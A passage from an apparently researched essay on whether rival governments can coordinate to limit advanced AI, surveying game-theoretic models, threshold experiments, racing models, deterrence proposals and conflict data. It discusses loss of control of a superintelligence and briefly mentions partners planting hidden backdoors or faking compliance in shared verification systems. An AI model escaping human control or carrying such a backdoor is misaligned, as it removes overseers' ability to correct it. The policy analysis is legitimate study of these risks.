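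The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong also worries that norms which everyone can accept for their own reasons will be too "thin" to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm with support from several traditions is sturdier than one that rests on a single tradition. That depends on how long each party's reasons last, because a rule that needs every party will fail once any of them loses its reason to support it. Suppose one government supports a limit on training because it fears losing control of its own systems, and another because it is behind and wants time to catch up. Once the second has caught up, its reason is gone. Stix and Maas similarly call such agreements brittle because the parties never examined why they agreed, so they cannot tell when they will stop agreeing.

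### What rivals could safely work on

Even governments that want to avoid the same disaster may be wary of working together on it, because research on making AI safe can also make it more useful. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind the raters prefer. This makes the system better behaved and also a better product.

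In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, tried to work out where this problem is smallest. They examined four areas of research for four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden way into a shared system.

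| Area | What the partners would do | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Develop ways to confirm claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors might learn about chips or security systems, and a partner might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Write common procedures, such as when to report an AI incident | States might bend the standards to their own advantage |
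| Infrastructure | Build software and computing clusters for safety research | Partners could use the same equipment to build more powerful systems |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what a system can do | Tests might reveal military secrets or show a rival how to get more out of its own systems |

Verification and protocols looked most suitable for cooperation. A verification method can confirm a claim that a country has already made while revealing little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. Protocols mostly record what all the parties already know, so they contain little worth stealing.

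Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out a system's best performance, and the techniques they use are themselves valuable. When researchers told language models to "think step by step", the models did much better on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Shared infrastructure is risky because a cluster that can run large safety experiments can also run other large experiments.

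Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning about each area, with examples, and did not try to measure the benefits. They do not rule out work on infrastructure or evaluations. They do show that rivals can find joint activities that require little sacrifice, but a limit on AI would require much more than the activities they recommend. For example, two governments could jointly invent a way to measure compute without agreeing to use less of it.

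### When fear of a disaster is enough

The economist Scott Barrett has studied when a common danger can make countries accept such a sacrifice. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) analyses a climate that changes gradually until it crosses a threshold and causes a catastrophe. If everyone knows where the threshold is, and avoiding it costs little compared with the damage, countries can easily coordinate through treaties. Barrett writes that "Nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself as well as on everyone else.

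Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). The students played in groups of ten and did not know that the game was about the climate. Each could buy the group up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each player in the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, knowing that neither was binding.

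Without the €15 penalty, this game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because even a cheap chip costs its buyer more than the €0.05 it earns him. With the penalty, if all ten players plan to buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6 each, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. A player who trusts the others therefore has no reason to buy fewer chips, which makes the game a stag hunt.

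In a second version, a computerised spinning wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. The group as a whole would do best to buy all 200. But each chip above the first hundred reduces the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it and €2 to the ten players together, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

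The students behaved much as the theory predicts. Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it, so uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. With an uncertain threshold, the groups bought an average of 77 chips, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold, and only one group reduced its chance of disaster, from 100 to 93 per cent. In a final version where both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, three groups reduced their chance of disaster, the best of them to 80 per cent. All four groups that had reduced their chance still suffered the disaster when the wheel was spun.

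Players who faced an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than those who knew it, but 82 per cent of them then gave less than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 per cent kept their pledges. But a group that knows the threshold can still fail because of one member. In each of the two groups that did, a single player gave far less than promised.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) worked out how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Call the width of the range in which the threshold might lie *R*, the loss *X*, the cost of an expensive chip *c* and its return to the buyer *b*. If everyone else does their part, one more chip reduces a player's expected loss by *X*/*R*, so it is worth buying as long as

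*X*/*R* + *b* ≥ *c*, or *R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*).

With a loss of €15, a cost of €1 and a return of €0.05, the limit is 15.8 chips. They tested the prediction on 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups for each range.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
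| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second row and the third, where the theory puts the limit. (The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups.)

In real life, people may start out very uncertain and learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, where 240 people in groups of six made contributions over ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning that placed the threshold within 10 per cent of its expected value led to more cooperation and a lower risk of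 catastrophe, though not reliably. A warning that placed it within 30 per cent did not help. A late warning may come after trust has broken down.

AI looks much more like the uncertain version of the game. Nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it, or how much compute it would take to build one. Bucknall and colleagues list questions that rivals might still work on together, including the level at which a model poses an unacceptable risk. The students at least knew that there was a threshold and what range it fell in. If the experiments are a guide, governments will announce impressive goals for AI safety, promise less than the goals require and then do less than they promised.

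But the formula also supports the optimist's case, because the tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss. If the students had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would have been about 105 chips, and full cooperation would have been an equilibrium even with a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200. Losing control of a superintelligence would be far worse than losing €100. Each government will act on the loss it expects, though. One that sees only a one in ten chance that the danger is real would count a loss of €100 as €10, and the limit would fall to about 10.5 chips. Neither of the German experiments tried a loss above €20, so it is unclear whether people would respond to much larger stakes as the formula implies. Buying nothing also remains an equilibrium however large the loss is, so even very frightened players would have to trust each other.

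A complete ban on superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares want, would keep governments well short of the threshold, so they would not need to locate it. This is like buying all 200 chips, the safest choice for the group but the most expensive for each player. Governments could also set a threshold of their own, such as a cap on compute, but crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so they would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, as governments did to protect the ozone layer. If a country would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to.

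### Who gains from the rule

A weakness in this argument is that governments would find it difficult to separate the danger of AI from their other disputes. The systems that might escape control are also expected to bring wealth and military power, and they already influence what people read. Researchers at the Global Solutions Initiative, a network of think tanks, make a version of this objection, arguing that competition for leadership in AI concentrates resources in a few hands, and that rival political systems produce conflicting rules, which increase the tension between them.

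Speech is the clearest case of values making agreement difficult. Stix and Maas consider policies against AI-generated disinformation a natural subject for agreement between their two camps of researchers. It would be a terrible subject for the United States and China, because they would first have to agree on who decides what is false. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals who want to develop evaluations together could test whether systems produce false or biased content, because such tests reveal no military secrets. But the rivals would need a shared view of what counts as false or biased. Testing whether a system can help somebody make a pathogen raises fewer political questions but involves far more dangerous information, so the subjects that are safest to share may be the hardest to agree on.

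Technical standards have winners and losers too. Bucknall and colleagues describe a World Trade Organisation agreement that obliges countries to use international standards so that they don't favour their own firms. Chinese actors pushed standards that suited them through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and could then use the agreement to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues add that such abuse is the exception, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

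Countries can fail to agree on a shared danger when some of them hope to gain an advantage from it, as with autonomous weapons. Machines that choose and attack targets on their own could escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it, which should worry every country. By 2018, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 28 countries supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed one, and China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not their development or production. Several of the countries best able to build such weapons were among those that did not support a full ban.

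ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues concede that powerful states and companies may have little incentive to cooperate, but point out that outsiders have changed their behaviour before. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage for the Pentagon, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The protest succeeded with Google but did not stop the project, and it is much harder to persuade a state to give up a capability than to persuade a company to give up one customer.

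The objection is right that no rule on AI would be purely technical. But an agreement on AI could still benefit both sides, unlike dividing the valley, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the danger is real, both governments would be better off under almost any workable limit than in the disaster, which leaves them to argue about the terms. That is the bargaining problem, and the side that gets the worse terms can accept compensation in some other form.

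This complicates the advice to keep the coalition to one issue. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a public campaign against superintelligence would lose supporters if it also opposed AI art, but other issues may persuade governments to join. Bengio expects countries without leading AI companies to sign only in exchange for a share of the benefits, and China would have an interest in looser American export controls. A government that asks for chips in return for its signature may fear the danger as much as any other, and ask only because it knows its signature is valuable.

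## The case that rivalry is the obstacle, whatever people value

Two governments could want the same kind of world, agree on how dangerous AI is, and still race to build it. Each might fear that if it slows down, the other will build it first and be able to dictate terms. People who see rivalry as the main obstacle think that agreeing about values, or even about the danger, would not remove it.

The atomic bomb is a common example. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that his team showed this was improbable, but that he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The United States carried on partly because it did not know how far Germany's bomb programme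 had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that if he had known the Germans would fail, he would have done nothing for the bomb.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of race, in which several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

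A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When *μ* is large, a team can seldom make up for a lack of skill by dropping its precautions.

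Suppose there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. (Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.) If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that then cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se* to it, the difference between the *s* it expects from winning and the *s*(1 − *e*) it expects from losing. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting when the gain, *εse*/*μ*, equals the cost, *ε*/2, which gives

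*s* = *μ*/(2*e*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and both teams begin with complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. When its rival does the same, their chances are even again, but each expects only 0.45. Each can still gain by cutting a little more than the other, so they continue until *s* = 0.5. At that point a team that cut to 0.4 would expect 0.24 instead of 0.25, so neither does. Although neither team misjudged the danger at any stage, each now expects half of what it did at the start, and whoever wins has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

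The table shows the probability of disaster in other cases, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* still at 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

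Enmity raises the risk because it makes winning worth more. Extra teams usually raise it too, because a team's recklessness does harm only if that team wins. With *n* teams, each would win only one time in *n* without cutting its precautions, so it has less to lose by cutting them, and its level of safety falls to *μ*/(*en*).

More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities raises the risk. Teams that know nothing about their own strength all choose the same middling level of safety. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice depends on the gap *Δ* between the two best teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. It would rather let the leader win if *s* − *Δ* is less than *s*(1 − *e*), which is true as long as *s* is below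 *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to *Δ*/*e*, which means none if the two teams are level.

These results have exceptions. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced the assumption that the highest score always wins with a model in which luck plays a part, as it does in real research. Teams that learn about each other may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners. In this model, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge except where a small lead made victory very likely. That is reassuring for anyone who wants an agreement on AI, since rivals could hardly keep one without learning something about each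 other's progress.

Enmity in this model measures how much each team minds the other winning, not how far their values differ. If neither team cared which of them won, both could take full precautions and neither would have a reason to cut back on them. But two companies with the same mission statement may each want the whole market, and two governments that both prize security above all else may fear being at each other's mercy. Shared values reduce enmity only if they make the loser less afraid of what the winner will do. Britain would probably not take great risks to get a new weapon before the United States did, though the two countries compete in other ways.

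Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a merger in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It. They compare a joint international project to a group of alchemists, who cannot turn lead into gold by working together. Armstrong and colleagues' model lets a team choose complete safety if it is willing to be slow, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody yet knows how to achieve that at any speed. They also doubt that the project's managers would keep refusing to go ahead. The operators at Chernobyl had attempted their test three times before the attempt that destroyed the reactor, and NASA postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times before going ahead. If they are right, ending the rivalry would remove a reason for haste but would not make the technology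 safe.

### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety research can make a dangerous race worse. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. At any point a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it safely, but its rival may act first.

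In one of their examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is a step ahead of the other. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states can hold off, and they use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use the most powerful version at once. If researchers reduce the risk from 21 per cent to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent, because states that would have waited no longer do. Even if the risk fell to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, the overall chance of disaster would still be slightly higher than the original 4 per cent or so.

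Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. It does not occur if the states were going to use the most powerful version anyway, as bitter rivals often are, and then any improvement in safety is a gain. In practice, it is hard to know which case applies. Stafford and colleagues point to fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers had held back from using for fear of mistakes. Research that made these weapons somewhat more reliable might persuade governments to deploy them while serious risks remained. They suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing such results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states prefer it.

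This is a warning against one sort of cooperation, not all safety research. It applies where fear is holding somebody back. If companies already release their most capable systems as soon as they can, there is less restraint to lose.

The same model differs from Armstrong's on when a race is most dangerous. In Armstrong's model, a tie is the worst case if everyone knows where everyone stands. Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap if enmity is high and the laggard is good enough to have a chance. They compare the laggard to a runner who is barely in contention and can win only by cutting a corner. A runner who is level can hope to win fairly, and one who is far behind gives up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found something similar with human players. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while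 those behind had stronger incentives to take risks. After controlling for position and the history of play, players' general taste for risk did not significantly predict their choices.

A leader may therefore have to give the laggard a reason not to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances the pact enforces itself, since each side would lose by breaking it.

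### Competition in the long run

Rivalry can also shape the future without anybody causing a disaster. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the result an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer or a farmer's descendant, though humanity never decided that farming was better.

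Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, names three things that could prevent this from happening again:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let many governments do the same by agreement.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each community live as it likes, because its neighbours could not conquer it however efficient they became.

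Assadi finds it hard to see how anything other than a world government, coordination or defence could prevent an evolutionary future, in which competition decides what happens. If nothing else can, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone who gives a world government an even chance, coordination an even chance without a world government, and defence an even chance without either must accept at least a one in eight chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, but he argues that a person would need to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

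Assadi discusses a good deal of evidence from modern life against his own argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, and they have not been outcompeted by countries that don't, although he thinks the policy costs them money and harms their health. Old constitutions and religions survive without being obviously efficient. He replies that people today are rich enough to afford such choices, and that technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate bad ones. Both conditions may end. He thinks AI could also help people to choose, because systems that kept the same goals indefinitely could carry out a decision long after the people who made it had died.

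Assadi asks whether anything could restrain competition permanently, but a limit on AI might only need to last until people knew how to build it safely. His three conditions are still a useful list for AI policy, and discussions of treaties tend to leave out one of them, defence. A country that could protect itself from a rival's superintelligence would have much less reason to hurry.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives a reason to think that even a temporary limit would be hard to agree on. It argues that most coordination problems become easier with time. Countries that overfish begin in a prisoner's dilemma, but it turns into a stag hunt because they meet every season and can punish each other, the damage becomes obvious, and nobody can profit once the sea is empty. The essay predicts that climate change will follow the same course more slowly. AGI is different because using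 the technology does not deplete its benefits and may even extend the leader's lead. The race might also have only one round, and a rival's progress and precautions are both largely invisible.

Nuclear weapons also offered an enormous prize but did not lead to the same outcome. The essay attributes this to a country's ability to survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, sensors that could detect tests, and the decades available for diplomacy. A country that came second in the race for a controllable superintelligence might be unable to retaliate.

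The claim about climate change is optimistic. In the German experiments described earlier, groups that did not know where the threshold lay stayed in a prisoner's dilemma, and nearly all of them suffered the disaster. The essay concludes that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma because it assigns the highest payoff to a player who races while the other holds back. But it acknowledges that this payoff is real only if the racer can control what it builds. If racing makes control less likely, the temptation to race shrinks and the game becomes more like a stag hunt. That change would have to come from evidence and persuasion, because AGI has nothing like a collapsing fishery to bring it about.

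### Why the winner might regret it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman ask whether a lone racer really does best. They accept two assumptions that they think anyone who wants America to race must make, and ask what follows. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They do not try to show that superintelligence is near or hard to control.

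On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Secrecy would not solve this problem. Rivals who can steal the research will keep pace, as the Soviet Union did with secrets from the Manhattan Project, and those who can't will have more reason to attack. They might hold back if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

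A project that survived this could still lose control of what it built, and a machine able to overpower every army would be the worst possible machine to lose control of. Its abilities would also have to grow very fast, before other countries could catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if the machine obeyed its owners, it would give them the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive such a victory.

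They conclude that a state would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone. In the layout used earlier, their illustrative numbers are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an easy stag hunt, because a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But the numbers illustrate the conclusion and are not evidence for it. For a reader who thinks that winning alone is worth 11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

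Another of their examples shows more clearly what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose America thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If American leaders regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, they will build, since 10 per cent is less than 20. They would stop if they raised their estimate of the risk of losing control to 25 per cent. They would also stop if inspections cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent, without anyone changing their mind about the technology.

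Katzke and Futerman offer their argument only against people who expect AI to bring a sudden and overwhelming advantage, and against them it succeeds. It has much less force against a government that expects AI to steadily improve its economy and army, because such a government can want to stay ahead without expecting a sudden advantage. They accept this, and distinguish a general technological lead from a race to superintelligence. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because both use the same chips and laboratories.

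*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) challenges the idea that a large enough danger will stop a race, using a model in which players race however large the catastrophe is and deploy as if there were no risk. This might happen if a rival is certain to deploy and is as likely as you are to lose control. You then face the same catastrophe whether you deploy or not, so only the prize affects your decision. Frightening both governments would not help in that situation. Each would need some reason to believe that the other might stop.

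### A lead or a threat instead of an agreement

Many people in Washington do not believe that China would stop, and would rather rely on being ahead. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year, Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve robust military superiority. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented AI as a race America has to win, and proposed to win it with lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American technology to allies.

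There is a serious argument for seeking a lead. A treaty protects a country only while the others keep it, and a secret breach could be impossible to reverse, whereas a lead does not depend on anyone's promise. A lead also gives a country time to work on safety. In Armstrong's model, when everyone's position is public, the leader can maintain a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of only 0.2, while a lead of 0.8 allows 0.8. People who would use a lead for safety can argue that they take safety more seriously than those who trust Beijing to keep its word. And if somebody must win, many people would prefer it to be a country with courts and elections.

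But by the same formula, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and a race for dominance is likely to increase enmity. The leader also eventually has to use its lead to take precautions, though it will be under pressure to extend it. Stafford and colleagues describe the dangerous case as a lead that a hostile rival can only just close. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so acting on the belief that China will not stop may help make it true. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

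Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals deter each other instead. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. Because each side would expect its own bid to fail, neither would make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening America's own industry.

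Katzke and Futerman predict much the same behaviour and regard it as a reason not to race. The disagreement is over whether the threat of attack would prevent war or cause it. A deterrent has the advantage of needing neither trust nor a signed agreement, and Roussel and colleagues include the proposal among mechanisms that could bring both states to a mutual pause. But each side would have to know what the other was building and how close it was to the forbidden point, and nobody knows where that point is. A government could wait until it was too late to act, or it could act on a false alarm and perhaps start a war between nuclear powers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Clear limits and some means of checking them would help a good deal, and two governments that had both would already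 have most of what an agreement requires.

Others oppose strong global rules because they fear whoever would enforce them. An authority that could stop every country from building superintelligence would need to monitor every large data centre and be able to act against countries that refused to comply, and it might be hard to remove. Assadi says that a world government would let leaders, rather than everyone, choose the future. He also notes that leaders could stay in power indefinitely if people stopped dying of old age, and warns that efforts to restrain competition could pose serious risks of their own.

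This fear is reasonable, but a race does not avoid the danger, because a single company or security agency could end up controlling the winning system. The risk also depends on the rule. A joint project to build superintelligence, with a ban on everyone else, would give extraordinary power to those who ran it. An agreement that nobody builds it would give its inspectors a lot of information but no superintelligence. Governments could also enforce the rule themselves, as they do with most treaties, although they would then have to trust each other more.

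### The beliefs that decide the game

Roussel and colleagues extended Armstrong's model to show when a race becomes a stag hunt. Each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for safety. A state that pauses might still win, but is less likely to. A safe victory is worth 1, and the winner's advantage is the share of that value the loser misses out on. Losing control harms both states by *C*, which can be larger than 1 because extinction may be worse than victory is good. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following thresholds.

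| What the states believe | Racing is the only stable outcome if *C* is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything and the more capable side will probably win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but the result is harder to predict | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps 30 per cent of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but racing carries only a 5 per cent risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

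Between the two thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, where either outcome is stable and which one they reach depends on trust. In the last row the upper threshold falls because the model ties speed to corner-cutting, so a racer who takes fewer risks also gains less ground. The exact figures depend on the form of the model, which treats each state as a single decision-maker with one choice to make. But it makes sense that a government would be more willing to pause if it thinks that losing control would be terrible, that coming second would be bearable, or that it could not be sure of winning.

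When one state is well ahead, it and its rival may face different incentives, like the frightened leader and the hopeful laggard described earlier. Rivals may also hold different beliefs. A Chinese official who doubts the danger will see an American proposal for a pause as an attempt to preserve America's lead, even if the proposal is sincere. An American official who hears China promise to catch up may conclude that China would never stop, even if it only fears being left behind.

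The people who decide may not weigh a lead in AI against the risk of catastrophe as a state would. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration faces an election every four years, so a lead that voters can see now may count for more than a possible later catastrophe. Each government also has to guess what the other believes, partly from public statements. When the White House announces that America must win the race, officials in Beijing learn how much the American government values winning.

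## Whether enemies can cooperate while their conflict lasts

Armed conflict has been getting worse. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most in any year since its figures begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, compared with two in 2023. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), 13 of the 65 were wars, meaning at least 1,000 battle deaths within the year, and organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. Some of the fighting revived old disputes. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, describes several dormant border conflicts that turned violent, and the states that fought in 2025 included India and Pakistan, which have been in dispute since the two countries were founded.

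UCDP counts a conflict only in years when fighting kills at least 25 people. Its list would therefore omit two governments that had argued over an island for a century without firing a shot, and it does not record cooperation between enemies. The sceptic can use these figures to show that governments and rebels often fight, but not how often enemies fail to cooperate.

### How conflicts end

Joakim Kreutz, writing for the German development institute IDOS (2015), examined 357 occasions between 1946 and 2012 when the fighting in a civil war stopped.

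| How the fighting ended | Share of cases | Share that then had ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 35% | 61% |
| Peace agreement | 12% | 48% |
| Ceasefire | 13% | 47% |
| No clear outcome | 41% | 31% |

Only about one in eight conflicts ended with a peace agreement, and fewer than half of those agreements brought ten years of peace. Peace after a victory looks more durable, but Kreutz warns against concluding that outsiders should let one side win. Victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and peace agreements after almost five years, so the agreements had to repair far more damage. He found only nine victories in wars that had lasted five years or more.

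The largest group, conflicts that ended through "no or low activity" under the coding rules of UCDP (2010), is also the least certain, because the label may only mean that deaths fell below the threshold. If deaths rise again a few years later, the data show a failed peace, though the people living there may not have experienced any peace. More recent wars may be even harder to settle. *Organized violence 1989–2018* reports that the rise in conflicts up to 2018 brought no matching rise in peace agreements, and that many of the newer conflicts involved religious claims or foreign intervention, both of which make a settlement less likely.

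Another popular figure, that 5 per cent of conflicts are intractable, comes from *The Five Percent*, a 2011 book by the psychologist Peter Coleman. In *Trying to Make the Impossible Possible*, Lamiell traces it to the political scientists Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, who studied 1,166 international rivalries since 1816. But a rivalry in their data could be a single clash between two states. They classed 63 as enduring, which required at least six militarised disputes over at least 20 years. This measures how long and how often two states clashed, and some of the 63, such as the rivalry between France and Germany, ended for good. The data don't cover marriages or disputes over abortion either, although Coleman's college advertised his book with the claim that intractable conflicts, including bad divorces, make up "only about five percent of all disputes".

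The 5 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that the other 95 per cent of serious conflicts can be solved, and it does not show that the 5 per cent are impossible to solve. *Intractable Conflicts* (2010) treats intractability as a matter of degree that can change over time. For instance, a conflict can become easier to settle once the leaders whom the other side blames have gone.

*The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, by Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay, is a better source on disputes over land because it includes the peaceful ones. It lists 843 cases in which officials of one state explicitly claimed specific territory that another state held. A claim ends when the government stops making it, whether because of a conquest, an agreement or a ruling, or because it quietly gave up. The list excludes demands for independence, so it leaves out many of the most bitter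 conflicts, including the Palestinian demand for a state.

In 2001, 51 claims were still open in Asia, nearly half of the world total, which implies that roughly seven in eight of the 843 claims had ended by then. Fewer than half of claims led to a threat or use of military force (33 to 46 per cent, depending on the period). Of the 45 claims that began after the Cold War, only six had led to deaths by 2001, though these newer claims had had less time to turn violent. Even governments that did threaten each other usually kept talking. ICOW, the project that collected the data, recorded 205 militarised disputes and 1,004 peaceful attempts at a settlement for an earlier set of 191 claims.

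A claim can end without a just settlement, since the stronger state may simply have won. But sceptics who think disputes go on forever are relying on cases that are famous because they did not end.

### Why a war can happen when both sides would prefer a deal

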